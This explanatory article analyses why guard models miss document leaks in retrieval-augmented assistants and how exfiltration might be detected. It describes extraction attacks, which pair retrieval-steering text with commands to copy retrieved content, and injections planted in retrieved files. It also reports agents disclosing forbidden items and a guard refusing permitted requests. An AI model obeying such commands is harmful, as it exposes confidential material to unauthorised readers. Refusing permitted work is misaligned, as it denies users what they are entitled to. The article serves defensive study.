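# Why content-safety categories miss leaks from retrieval systems, and how to detect document exfiltration

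## Retrieval systems, guard models and how documents leak

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using documents that were not in its training data. A RAG system searches a document collection for passages related to a question and gives the model both the passages and the question. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced the technique in 2020, and companies have since used it to build chat assistants that answer questions about manuals, contracts, patient records and email archives.

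A retrieval system can repeat anything it retrieves. A leak occurs when it discloses protected document content to someone not entitled to it, whether by accident or because of an attack. Many companies add a guard model, which is a separate classifier that labels the language model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. But developers train guard models to recognise harmful content, such as threats or instructions for building weapons, while a leaked salary table is ordinary text that has reached the wrong reader.

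### One question, from query to answer

When an employee asks the company assistant how much parental leave the company offers, much of the work needed to find the answer is already done. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into an offline and an online phase. In the offline phase, software cuts each document into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves as single units. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Chunk size is a compromise because large chunks obscure the central point and small ones break up the meaning (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

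The online phase starts with the employee's question. According to *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025), the system embeds the question, compares its vector with the stored ones and picks the *k* closest chunks, where *k* is usually small. It joins those chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer from that prompt and from what it learned in training.

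In the example, the closest chunks might be the leave policy, an FAQ page, and an HR email about a named colleague's medical leave. The email's wording resembles the question, so it gets into the prompt unless the operator has added a check on what the employee may read.

Products often add stages such as a rewriter that rephrases the query or a reranker that reorders the chunks. In AI agents, which choose among several tools, the model first selects a tool and then writes the search request itself, so the user's words do not reach the retriever directly. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this complication.

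### What a guard model reads and returns

According to *SoK*, a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a guard can act before, during or after generation. The two common types are input guards, which read the user's query before generation, and output guards, which read the query and the answer afterwards. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the normal arrangement in RAG systems, and neither guard receives the retrieved documents.

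| Stage | Text present | What the guard receives |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The user's question | Input guard: the question |
| Retrieval | The *k* closest chunks | Nothing |
| Assembled prompt | Operator's instructions, chunks, question | Nothing |
| Answer | The model's reply | Output guard: question and reply |

For the question about leave, the input guard receives one harmless sentence, and the output guard receives that sentence and a polite reply. The reply may mention the colleague's diagnosis, but the output guard has no copy of the email to compare it with and no record of who is asking.

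Giving the retrieved documents to the guard can also make its verdicts less accurate. She et al. added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful queries and compared the verdicts of five guards with and without the passages. On average, 10.9% of input verdicts and 8.4% of output verdicts flipped, mostly from right to wrong. The experiment tested harmful requests, not leaks, but it suggests that a guard trained on conversations alone becomes less reliable when retrieved text is added.

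Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, shows how a conversation becomes a verdict. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from a general language model with seven billion parameters and trained it further on part of a set of 13,997 hand-labelled examples. At each use the guard receives four things in one block of text:

- a numbered list of harm categories with their definitions, known as a harm taxonomy;
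- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's;
- the conversation;
- the required output format.

The guard model's reply begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1.

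Inan and colleagues wanted the guard to judge only by the categories in its input, so for some training examples they deleted every violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe". Under that training, "safe" is the correct output for a confidential contract when the guard's taxonomy has no category for confidentiality.

### From a score to an alarm

An operator turns scores into alarms by choosing a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that do. Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail, which is one minus the true positive rate.

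Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five legitimate questions score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four attacks and one of the five questions, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but catches only two attacks, so the true positive rate falls to 50% and the false positive rate to 0%.

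Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate use, with ties counting half. In the example, the attack scores higher in 17 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Because AUROC covers every threshold, including those with more false alarms than any company would tolerate, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at the threshold used in practice.

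### How documents get out

A RAG system can leak without being attacked, because an ordinary question can draw out too much, as the question about leave did. In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and distinguished between leakage caused by the system's own workings and leakage caused by deliberate manipulation. In one of their examples, a request about financial agreements between companies unintentionally reveals the terms of a contract. They also found that few papers state which form of leakage they protect against, although papers on attacks define their attacks clearly.

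A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat came close to this kind of accident. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) reports that the assistant summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the cause as a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and dates the first customer reports to 21 January 2026. Those folders are in a user's own mailbox, so it is not clear that anyone read a message they had no right to read. Still, the assistant processed text that a control should have kept from it, with no attacker involved.

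A user may also set out to exfiltrate documents, which means deliberately removing protected content from a system. One form of exfiltration is the extraction attack, a series of queries meant to make a RAG system disclose as much of its collection as possible. The attacker only needs to be able to send queries and read answers, as any ordinary user can. A detector can look for evidence in the wording, number and range of the queries, and in answers that resemble stored text.

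In other cases the user asks a harmless question, but a retrieved document contains a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. A user can type such text, but someone can also hide it in a web page, an email or a shared file that the system later retrieves. Mu and colleagues class this as an indirect attack, carried by external data. The model receives the hidden instruction in the same prompt as the question. The instruction may direct it to put other retrieved content into the answer or send that content out through another channel, as researchers have shown in deployed products. An input guard that checks only the query misses the instruction, which enters the prompt after that check.

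### The two parts of an extraction attack

Most of the measurements concern deliberate extraction by a user, and these attacks share a structure. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes each query as an information part, which steers the retriever towards some region of the collection, joined to a command part, which tells the language model to reproduce whatever the retriever found. The *LeakDojo* benchmark (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) uses the same division.

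To extract much text, a query needs both wording that steers retrieval toward particular documents and a command to copy what is retrieved. Without the command, the model usually gives a normal answer that draws on a sentence or two of the retrieved text. If the steering is poor, the model copies the same few chunks repeatedly. Over a long attack, the attacker therefore has to keep changing the steering text but can reuse the command. A detector can look for the command in a single query, but steering is visible mainly in how a user's queries spread across the collection.

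One published attack, IKEA, does not use the command. The attacker asks ordinary-looking questions on many topics and collects the answers, which Qi and colleagues found to be mostly paraphrase. The attack produces fact-level leaks, which convey a protected fact in different words, rather than verbatim leaks, which reproduce the source's wording.

### How much leaks from an undefended system

Zhang and colleagues ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, against four collections: scientific papers, medical texts, financial questions and answers, and 577,401 emails from the energy company Enron. The main results cover six language models and are averaged over three undefended versions of the RAG system. A chunk counted as leaked if its ROUGE-L recall against the answer exceeded 0.5, meaning that more than half of its words appeared in the answer in the same order, though not necessarily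 side by side. This test catches verbatim and near-verbatim leaks but can miss a good paraphrase.

Their main measure is cumulative chunk leakage, the number of distinct chunks leaked divided by the maximum that *N* queries could leak, *k* × *N*. The table shows this measure for the Enron emails under two of the attacks: PoR, which builds new queries from keywords in earlier answers, and RAG-Thief, which tries to continue passages it has already obtained. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

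| Model | First release | IFEval score | Leakage under PoR | Leakage under RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | December 2025 | 92.5% | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 86.3% | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 91.5% | 73.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | April 2025 | 86.5% | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3-235B | April 2025 | 85.2% | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 76.2% | 6.8% | 64.4% |

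The 88.3% is the highest figure in the benchmark. The same attack obtained only 6.8% from DeepSeek-V3, mostly because that model obeyed the command less often. Zhang and colleagues measured the two parts of the attack separately and found that the product of the two rates comes close to the total leakage. With Gemini-3-flash, PoR's queries retrieved 88.4% of the possible distinct chunks, and every query triggered a leak. With DeepSeek-V3, they still retrieved 75.4%, but only 12.0% of queries triggered a leak.

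That does not make DeepSeek-V3 a safe choice. RAG-Thief, which words its command differently, extracted 64.4% from it but almost nothing from GPT-5.1, so a company that tests its system against one attack learns little about how it will handle another.

Models with higher IFEval scores tended to leak on a larger share of queries (r = 0.578, p = 0.039). The correlation accounts for about a third of the variation between models, and the reversals in the table show that other factors also matter considerably. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in separate experiments, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more retrieved text on command than two small open models did. They attribute the difference to better instruction-following, which is plausible because an extraction command is itself an instruction. However, all six models in the table came out before 2026, so the benchmark cannot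 show whether developers have trained later models to refuse such commands.

In LeakDojo, RAG systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved text also tended to leak more, and adding a summariser reduced both the leakage and the faithfulness of the answers. Adding the guard model Llama Guard 3 to one of the systems only slightly reduced leakage from the attacks in their original form.

The percentages are shares of the most that 200 queries could have leaked, not of the whole collection. If *k* is the five chunks that the retriever finally returned, that maximum was 1,000 chunks, and 88.3% of it is about 880 emails, or 0.15% of the Enron archive. Smaller collections are more exposed. In a longer run of PoR, coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 83.7% after 6,000. Attackers may now need far fewer queries. Coşğun and Küpçü (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, report extracting half of a collection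 with up to 6.77 times fewer queries than earlier methods.

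## Deciding what counts as a leak

Every leakage rate depends on a rule for what counts as a leak. LeakDojo's word-overlap rule, for example, can miss a complete paraphrase of an email, yet it counts a long quotation as a leak even if the reader wrote the email. An operator who wants an alarm must also decide which events should set it off before measuring its true and false positive rates.

Suppose a company's document collection includes a personnel memo with the sentence "Ruth Adeyemi's post will close on 30 June." The head of HR and Adeyemi's manager are allowed to read it. Her colleagues are not, and neither is Adeyemi until HR has spoken to her. People use the word "leak" for at least five things that could happen to this memo.

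| Event | Example | What a detector has to examine, besides who is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | The answer reprints the sentence | The answer and the memo |
| Personal identifier | The answer gives Adeyemi's payroll number from the memo's header | The answer and a pattern or list of identifiers |
| Fact in new words | The answer mentions that Ruth is leaving at the end of June | The meaning of the answer and of the memo |
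| Retrieval without permission | The memo enters the prompt for a colleague's question | The retrieval log and the access list |
| Revealed presence | The assistant declines to discuss "the memo about Ruth Adeyemi's post" | Whether the answer would differ if the memo were absent |

These events can occur separately. If the memo enters the prompt for a colleague's question about parking, and the answer covers only parking, none of the memo has reached the colleague. Strictly, that is a failed access check and not yet a leak, but once the memo is in the prompt, only the model's choice of words keeps it out of the answer. The refusal in the last row is the reverse case, because it quotes nothing from the memo but still tells the colleague most of what matters.

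Arzanipour and colleagues define revealed presence using a guessing game. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the collection. The attacker sends a query, receives the answer and the document, and guesses where the document came from. The system protects membership if no efficient attacker can do more than negligibly better than chance. This matters most when membership is itself the secret, such as when a patient's record is in the collection for a particular treatment.

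The route matters as well as the content. Bodea and colleagues list five places where leakage can start: the stored documents, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answer, and the users' own prompts, which a system may log and later reuse. A detector that scans only answers will miss someone downloading the vector database.

### The formal definition of verbatim leakage

For copied wording, the 2025 threat model of Arzanipour and colleagues offers a short definition. Let *D* be the document collection, *S* ⊆ *D* its sensitive content and *y* the system's answer. Verbatim leakage occurs if

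there is an *s* ∈ *S* such that *s* ⊆ *y*.

A leak occurs when an answer contains a sensitive passage. This definition is useful because a program can check it by searching for strings, but an operator has to make several decisions before using it.

The result depends on the size of *s*. If *s* is the whole memo, an answer that reprints all but the last line passes the test, and if *s* is a single word, almost every answer fails. The definition also takes *S* as given, so someone must already have marked which content is sensitive. And because it applies to one answer at a time, it misses an attacker who collects half of a passage today and the other half tomorrow.

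The same paper uses a looser test for attack success, which requires the answer's similarity to some retrieved document to reach a threshold *τ*. This test tolerates small edits and could cover paraphrase with a suitable similarity function. But it drops the restriction to sensitive content, so an accurate quotation from the public holiday policy would also count as a successful attack.

Neither condition accounts for who is asking. If the head of HR and a colleague receive the same answer, *s* and *y* are the same, so the verdict is too. This is harmless in a threat model, which assumes that the person asking is an attacker. A deployed detector cannot assume this, so it also needs *A*(*s*), the set of people entitled to *s*. An answer is then a leak only if it discloses *s* to a reader outside *A*(*s*).

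### Contextual integrity

Deciding who belongs in that set is an old problem in the theory of privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, addresses it for public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. Established theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory results there, so she proposed asking whether the gathering and spreading of information fits the norms of the setting where it happens.

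Her later article *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) sets out the theory in its developed form. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its context, such as healthcare, education or the workplace. A full description of a flow has five parameters:

- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, whom the information is about;
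- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, confidence or legal requirement.

For the memo, the sender is the company's assistant, the subject is Adeyemi, and the information is a decision about her employment. The transmission principle might be "in confidence until HR has told her". If the recipient changes from her manager to a colleague, the flow becomes inappropriate. If HR then announces the closure to the whole team, the assistant can send that colleague the same sentence without breaching any norm. Nissenbaum therefore insists that an evaluator specify all five values, although she allows shortcuts in a closed setting, such as a hospital's access system, where some values hardly vary.

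Nissenbaum also rejects the idea that privacy means stopping the flow of information, since a doctor needs the diagnosis and a tax office needs the salary. On this view, a false alarm that keeps the memo from the head of HR blocks a proper flow without protecting anyone's privacy.

An access list only approximates these norms. A badly configured folder may let every employee open the memo. That flow is permitted but still inappropriate, and a detector that relies on the list won't flag it. Permission to read information also doesn't imply permission to share it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on AI agents that call outside tools, centers on this distinction. For example, an agent may have legitimate access to a postal address for a delivery but should not include it in a product-support request. Nissenbaum reports that a colleague has urged her to add the use of information as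 another parameter, and that she is increasingly persuaded.

Her theory covers personal information, but much of what companies protect, such as a contract price, is not about any person. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to company information. In each of its 125 simulated office tasks, an AI agent must write to a given recipient. Each task normally includes four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get. What the agent should withhold depends on the recipient. For example, a company's own negotiator needs to know the lowest price the company would accept, but revealing it to the other side would be damaging.

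The nine models tested disclosed at least one forbidden item in between 15.8% and 50.9% of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only about half of what the recipient needed, so its low rate came partly from leaving out information in general. For anyone building a detector, the more important figure is how often people agreed with the labels when they checked them, which was in 82.5% to 95.0% of cases. People can disagree about a company's norms, and this limits how certain any detector enforcing those norms can be.

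### Why a sentence alone cannot settle authorisation

Once a leak depends on the recipient, a limit follows for any detector that cannot see the recipient. The argument has four steps.

1. Take one sentence and consider every occasion on which the assistant shows it to someone. On a share *p* of those occasions the recipient is authorised. On the remaining 1 − *p* the disclosure is a leak.
2. A classifier that sees only the sentence has the same input every time, so it returns the same verdict every time.
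3. If the verdict is "safe", the classifier is wrong on every leak, a share of 1 − *p*. If the verdict is "leak", it is wrong on every authorised reading, a share of *p*.
4. Its error rate is therefore at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

Randomizing the verdict does not help. A classifier that flags the sentence with probability *r* has an expected error rate of *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*), which lies between the two values in step 3. A larger or better-trained model does not help either, because the limit comes from the input.

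Suppose the assistant shows the sentence about Adeyemi's post 40 times in a month, 34 times to the head of HR or her manager and 6 times to colleagues. Then *p* is 34/40, or 0.85. A classifier that always labels the sentence "safe" is wrong 6 times (15%), and one that always labels it "leak" is wrong 34 times (85%). No classifier whose only input is the sentence can be expected to have an error rate below 15%.

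The classifier that achieves the 15% error rate misses all six leaks. If 99% of the readers were authorised, the minimum error would fall to 1%, but the best classifier would still miss every leak. True and false positive rates show the problem more clearly. The classifier gives every leak of this sentence the same score as every authorised reading, so the two rates are always equal. All pairs are ties, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5, the value for guessing.

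Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) reached the same conclusion about the text used to train language models in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* They argued that judgements of privacy "require information beyond the text of a conversation", so neither a person nor a computer can make them without that information. One of their examples comes from the Enron emails, the collection that leaked so heavily in LeakDojo. An employee sends his wife's Social Security number to a colleague to set up insurance, which is appropriate, though sharing the number would be a serious leak in almost any other context.

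An output guard reads the user's question as well as the answer, so the limit applies to each combination of the two, with *p* as the share of authorised readers among the people who produce that combination. Clues in the question's wording can move *p* towards 0 or 1, which reduces the minimum error. But these clues are unreliable, because the head of HR and a curious colleague can type the same question, and a user can claim a false role.

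*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) includes a simulated conversation in which a language model plays a fraudster posing as an immigration officer. Another model, playing an applicant, asks for proof of identity several times but finally hands over her Social Security number. The exchange resembles official procedure. It is a leak because the officer is a fraudster, but that fact appears nowhere in the messages.

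Evidence about permission removes the limit only if the detector uses it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this with actions by AI agents, such as refunds and file deliveries. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with the same action in four contexts, and the evidence permitted the action in only two of the four. Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 contexts and all agreed on 186. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks gets exactly half of the 200 right, which is the limit above with *p* at 0.5.

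On the 160 contexts kept for testing, the guard model Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 lawful actions and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, so it was right 55% of the time. Its input included the evidence, but its harm taxonomy covers content safety and doesn't make that evidence relevant. When given the authorisation policy, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a guard model that accepts a written policy, both judged all 160 correctly. On 1,215 further requests taken from public examples for two access-control engines, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%, but Safeguard fell to 84.2%, mostly because it refused 174 requests that the policies permitted.

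### Leaks that text can reveal

The limit disappears when *p* is 0 or 1, so the text alone is enough to identify a leak of content that the assistant should never show to anyone. For example, only the owner of a private encryption key should have it, and no ordinary question requires an answer that includes it. Because the key has a recognisable format, a filter can flag it by matching the pattern, without knowing who is asking.

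Revealing a password isn't always a leak, because some passwords are meant to be shared. Brown and colleagues' table of secrets and their rightful readers includes a personal password file, which has one reader, but also passwords that people send to others and a company credit card that more than a hundred employees share. Giving an engineer the password to a test server may be a legitimate use of an assistant for IT staff.

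Whether disclosing a patient's identity number counts as a leak depends even more on context. A clinician needs the number to order a blood test, but a clerk in another department does not need it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) uses the same contrast, with a query that a system may answer for a clinician but not for an office clerk. A detector that recognises the number can identify the type of information, which is one of Nissenbaum's five parameters, but not who is receiving it.

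Ebead and colleagues varied the recipient and the need while keeping the type of information fixed. In their simulations, one language model held an identity number, a bank account number or a home address, and another asked for it. When a refund was due, for example, bank details could properly go to the billing office but not to a fellow student. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles, the holder always shared the details with the rightful recipient and never shared them when there was neither a need nor an entitled recipient. It failed more often when the need was real but the requester was the wrong recipient. The simulations tested models deciding whether to share information, not detectors, but a request in which only the recipient is wrong is the hard case for both.

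An operator can sometimes make the text alone enough to identify a leak by changing the rule. If a hospital decides that its assistant will never display patient numbers, *p* becomes 0 by policy and a pattern filter can enforce it, but clinicians must look the numbers up elsewhere. The filter will still miss some numbers. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of how neural networks memorise secrets, warns that lists of forbidden patterns cannot catch every sensitive sequence, because some have unknown formats or typing errors. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes the same criticism of tools that remove sensitive words from prompts but miss what the surrounding language reveals.

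Text can also show that someone is attempting extraction, which is separate from whether they may read a given passage. A command to reproduce everything the system has retrieved is suspicious from almost anyone. Detecting such commands will catch some leaks, but it will miss those prompted by ordinary questions, such as a colleague politely asking when Ruth is leaving.

### What published studies measure

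Researchers have rarely measured leaks directly. The best evidence is an October 2026 survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues, *Protection Is Not One Event*, which classifies papers by what their experiments measured rather than by what they claimed to protect.

Liu and colleagues searched three research databases up to 17 July 2026 and found 8,978 distinct records. They screened titles and abstracts, which left 925 candidates, and obtained 824 of these in full. Two of 32 trained annotators assessed each paper, and a third person settled disagreements. To qualify, a paper had to test a change to a retrieval system and report a measure of protection or attribution, which excluded papers that only described attacks. This left 112 papers, and a check of 1,200 rejected records added 6 more, for a total of 118. From this check, Liu and colleagues estimate that their screening missed about 27 eligible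 papers, including those 6. The annotators' agreement on the main classification was high (κ = 0.867, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

Each paper belongs to one of seven families, according to its main measurement.

| Main measurement | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protected wording in the answer, copied or closely paraphrased | 8 | 6.8% |
| Personal identifiers in the answer | 6 | 5.1% |
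| Source content reconstructed by another route, such as from stored vectors | 7 | 5.9% |
| A mathematical privacy bound or statistical proxy, with no leaked text observed | 6 | 5.1% |
| Suppression of forbidden retrieval or answers | 26 | 22.0% |
| Evidence that a system used a particular document or collection | 18 | 15.3% |
| Resistance to poisoned documents and prompt injection, or correct attribution of sources | 47 | 39.8% |

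The first three families measure disclosure or reconstruction of content, and together they hold 21 of the 118 papers (17.8%). Seven of these study reconstruction through routes other than answers. That leaves only 14 papers relevant to detecting leaks in answers, because they mainly score the text that a user receives.

No family of papers is devoted to leaks of facts in new words, although Liu and colleagues found in an experiment that blocking copied wording still let many facts through. There is a family of 18 papers on detecting whether a system holds a document, but most of them aim to help an owner prove that someone else's system has used a collection, for instance by planting watermarks. The detection they report as a success would be a leak for a hospital that wants to hide whose records it holds.

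A product's description does not reliably show which of these events its makers tested. Papers on rewriting retrieved passages before the model sees them fall into six of the seven families. The most common measure is attack success rate, but a low rate may mean that the system withheld personal data or only that it ignored a planted instruction. Buyers should ask which event counted as a success.

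The attackers in these studies were also weak. In 51 of the papers the attacker could send only one query, and 25 modelled no interactive querying. Only 11 included an adaptive attacker who could send several queries and adjust each one based on earlier answers, as any real user can. Only 16 considered an authorised user, such as a subscriber who may look up any article but may not copy the whole archive. Each answer that subscriber receives is permitted, but together the answers can leak the archive.

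The test documents were mostly undemanding too. The three most popular collections held general question-answering material with little to protect, while the Enron emails appeared in 12 papers. Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) reported that their method improved protection. Liu and colleagues attribute much of that success to easy tests, which researchers nearly always ran on their own defences.

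## Checking which harm categories cover confidentiality

Many guard models have a harm category called Privacy, and some have another for intellectual property or copyright. The definitions of these categories cover less than their names suggest, so a company worried about leaks could easily assume it has more protection than it does. Several widely used systems have neither category.

### What the current definitions cover

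AILuminate, an influential benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots against 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and defamation. Its privacy rule forbids answers that reveal sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could endanger someone's safety, accounts or money, such as home addresses, login credentials and bank account numbers. The intellectual-property rule is much shorter and forbids answers that may infringe someone's rights.

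*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters apply version 1.4 of the assessment standard, which keeps the same hazards. For most hazards, raters give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it helps someone carry it out. For privacy they use only the second score, and a 2 counts as a violation. Disclosed personal data can receive a 2 even without instructions, because the content is itself the harm. Raters judge the answer and use the prompt only as context, for example to identify whom the answer refers to. The procedure has no step for checking who received the answer.

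Meta based Llama Guard 3 on an earlier MLCommons list of 13 hazards and added a category for the abuse of code interpreters, according to the *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card. The *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card lists the same 14 categories and defines privacy violations as responses with "sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital, or financial security". The intellectual-property category covers responses that may violate any third party's rights. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), the version for images, also counts identifying a real person from a picture as a potential privacy violation.

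Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4 also has a broader definition of the privacy category, in optional descriptions that an operator can add to the guard's prompt. This definition covers any sensitive personal information about private individuals, whether or not it could undermine their security. The basic template gives only the category's name, "Privacy", so the guard applies whatever meaning it learned in training. The template has places for the categories, the user's messages and the assistant's answers, but none for retrieved documents or the user's permissions.

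Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the category that comes closest to covering leaks. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines this category as the "unauthorized sharing or disclosure" of sensitive identifying information, with examples including medical records, financial details and passwords. A separate copyright category covers reproduction without the owner's explicit permission. Both definitions depend on authorisation, but the guard's standard input contains only the policy, the categories and the conversation, so the guard cannot determine whether a disclosure was authorised unless the conversation includes evidence of permission.

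WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the only guard in this comparison with a category for an organisation's sensitive information. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) placed it in a privacy group with private information about individuals and copyright violations, and used these categories to build the training data. In use, the guard outputs three yes-or-no labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. An operator cannot tell from these labels whether an alarm concerned a trade secret or a threat.

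A privacy category can also be too broad for office use. One rule in *X-Guard* (2025) forbids any mention of details such as a name, address or phone number, while another covers identifying information that is not publicly available. Taken literally, the first rule would flag an assistant for telling an employee whom to call in the IT department.

The table compares the main systems. None has a standard input for the user's permissions.

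| System | Privacy category | Intellectual-property category | Receives retrieved documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons assessment standard 1.4 (2026) | Nonpublic personal information that could endanger someone's security | Possible violations of rights | No |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) and 4 (2025) | Almost the same as MLCommons | Possible violations of a third party's rights | No |
| ShieldGemma, text version (2024) | None | None | No |
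| OpenAI moderation endpoint, omni-moderation (2024) | None | None | No |
| WildGuard (2024) | Private information about individuals, sensitive information about organisations | Copyright violations | No |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Unauthorised disclosure of personal identifying information | Unauthorised use of copyrighted works | No |
| Granite Guardian 3 (2024–2025) | No separate category | None | Only to check whether they support the answer |
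| Azure AI Content Safety (2025) | None among its four harm categories; Microsoft offers personal-data detection separately | Separate detector for known published text | Only to check whether they support the answer |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (2025) | Separate filter for personal data | None | Only to check whether they support the answer |
| Google Model Armor (2025) | Separate filter for sensitive data | None | No |

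Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has 13 categories, all forms of harassment, hate, illicit behaviour, self-harm, sexual content or violence. A leaked contract would not match any category in either list.

IBM's Granite Guardian, Azure and Bedrock can compare an answer with the retrieved documents to catch statements that the model has invented. An answer scores well when the documents support everything in it, so a confidential memo copied word for word would get an excellent score.

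A guard with a privacy category can still miss privacy violations, and some guards without one detect many. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples generated from official policies. Llama Guard 4, which has a privacy category, flagged 3.4% of the unsafe examples based on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The smaller Granite Guardian, which has no privacy category, flagged 87.8%. Buyers can use category definitions to rule out unrealistic expectations, but they need tests to find out what a guard catches.

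### Where the lists came from

Developers first built classifiers of this kind to moderate public platforms. Google's Perspective, for example, scores comments for toxicity. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes existing moderation services as aimed mainly at public-facing harms such as toxicity and abuse. Anyone may read a post on a public platform, so the moderator has to decide only whether the post should be there, and the answer for a threat is the same whoever reads it.

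Newer systems often keep this link to public platforms. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) presents a moderation classifier that Singapore's government uses. Of the 26,207 texts in its training set, 20,333 were online comments. To compare the classifier with other moderators, the paper maps every system's categories onto six harms and excludes predictions outside them, including those about personal information. That is reasonable for a test of moderation, but the scores don't measure how well any of the systems protects confidential data.

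With chatbots, the classifiers also had to recognise requests that a model should refuse because the answer could help the user do harm, such as build a weapon or commit fraud. Rao and colleagues list identifying malicious intent in users' prompts as the first of WildGuard's goals. A customer who asks for next year's wholesale prices may have no malicious intent, and the answer contains no dangerous instructions, but it can still be a serious leak.

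The original Llama Guard had six categories, such as violence and hate, criminal planning, and sexual content. Llama Guard 2 added privacy and intellectual property, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page lists 11 categories for that version. The list still consists of content hazards, and the guard still classifies a piece of text as acceptable or not.

Other developers have good reasons to copy such a list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that merges the 12 AILuminate hazards into seven categories. The paper argues for using a public standard because verdicts based on a home-made taxonomy can't be compared across systems. The recipe leaves prompt injection to separate models with their own taxonomy. A developer who follows this approach gets comparable verdicts but also adopts the standard's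 definition of privacy.

The AILuminate standard is also limited for extraction attacks because it scores one prompt and one answer at a time and leaves out harm that builds up over repeated interactions. Software vendors have tried to connect its hazards to security risks, but imperfectly. Akka's *Hazard reference*, for instance, links both Privacy and Intellectual Property to the disclosure of sensitive information, but no hazard to attacks on retrieval systems.

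### How training examples narrow a category

Developers train a guard on labelled examples as well as a written definition, and the examples determine how it treats cases that the definition leaves open. If all the privacy examples are requests to track down a stranger's address, the guard is unlikely to apply the category to a board memo.

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, many of them synthetic. Rao and colleagues used a language model to generate harmful requests in each of 13 categories, then had a group of models write both refusals and compliant answers. They gave the models no confidential documents to quote, so a compliant answer to a request for an organisation's secrets had to draw on the model's general knowledge or be made up. A RAG system, however, may reproduce a real document in response to a polite question.

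To discourage false alarms, Rao and colleagues also included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, some of them about public information or the private lives of fictional characters. These examples teach a guard to distinguish private facts about real people from public or fictional ones. This distinction is useful for a public chatbot, but it does not help protect a colleague's salary, which is private whoever asks for it.

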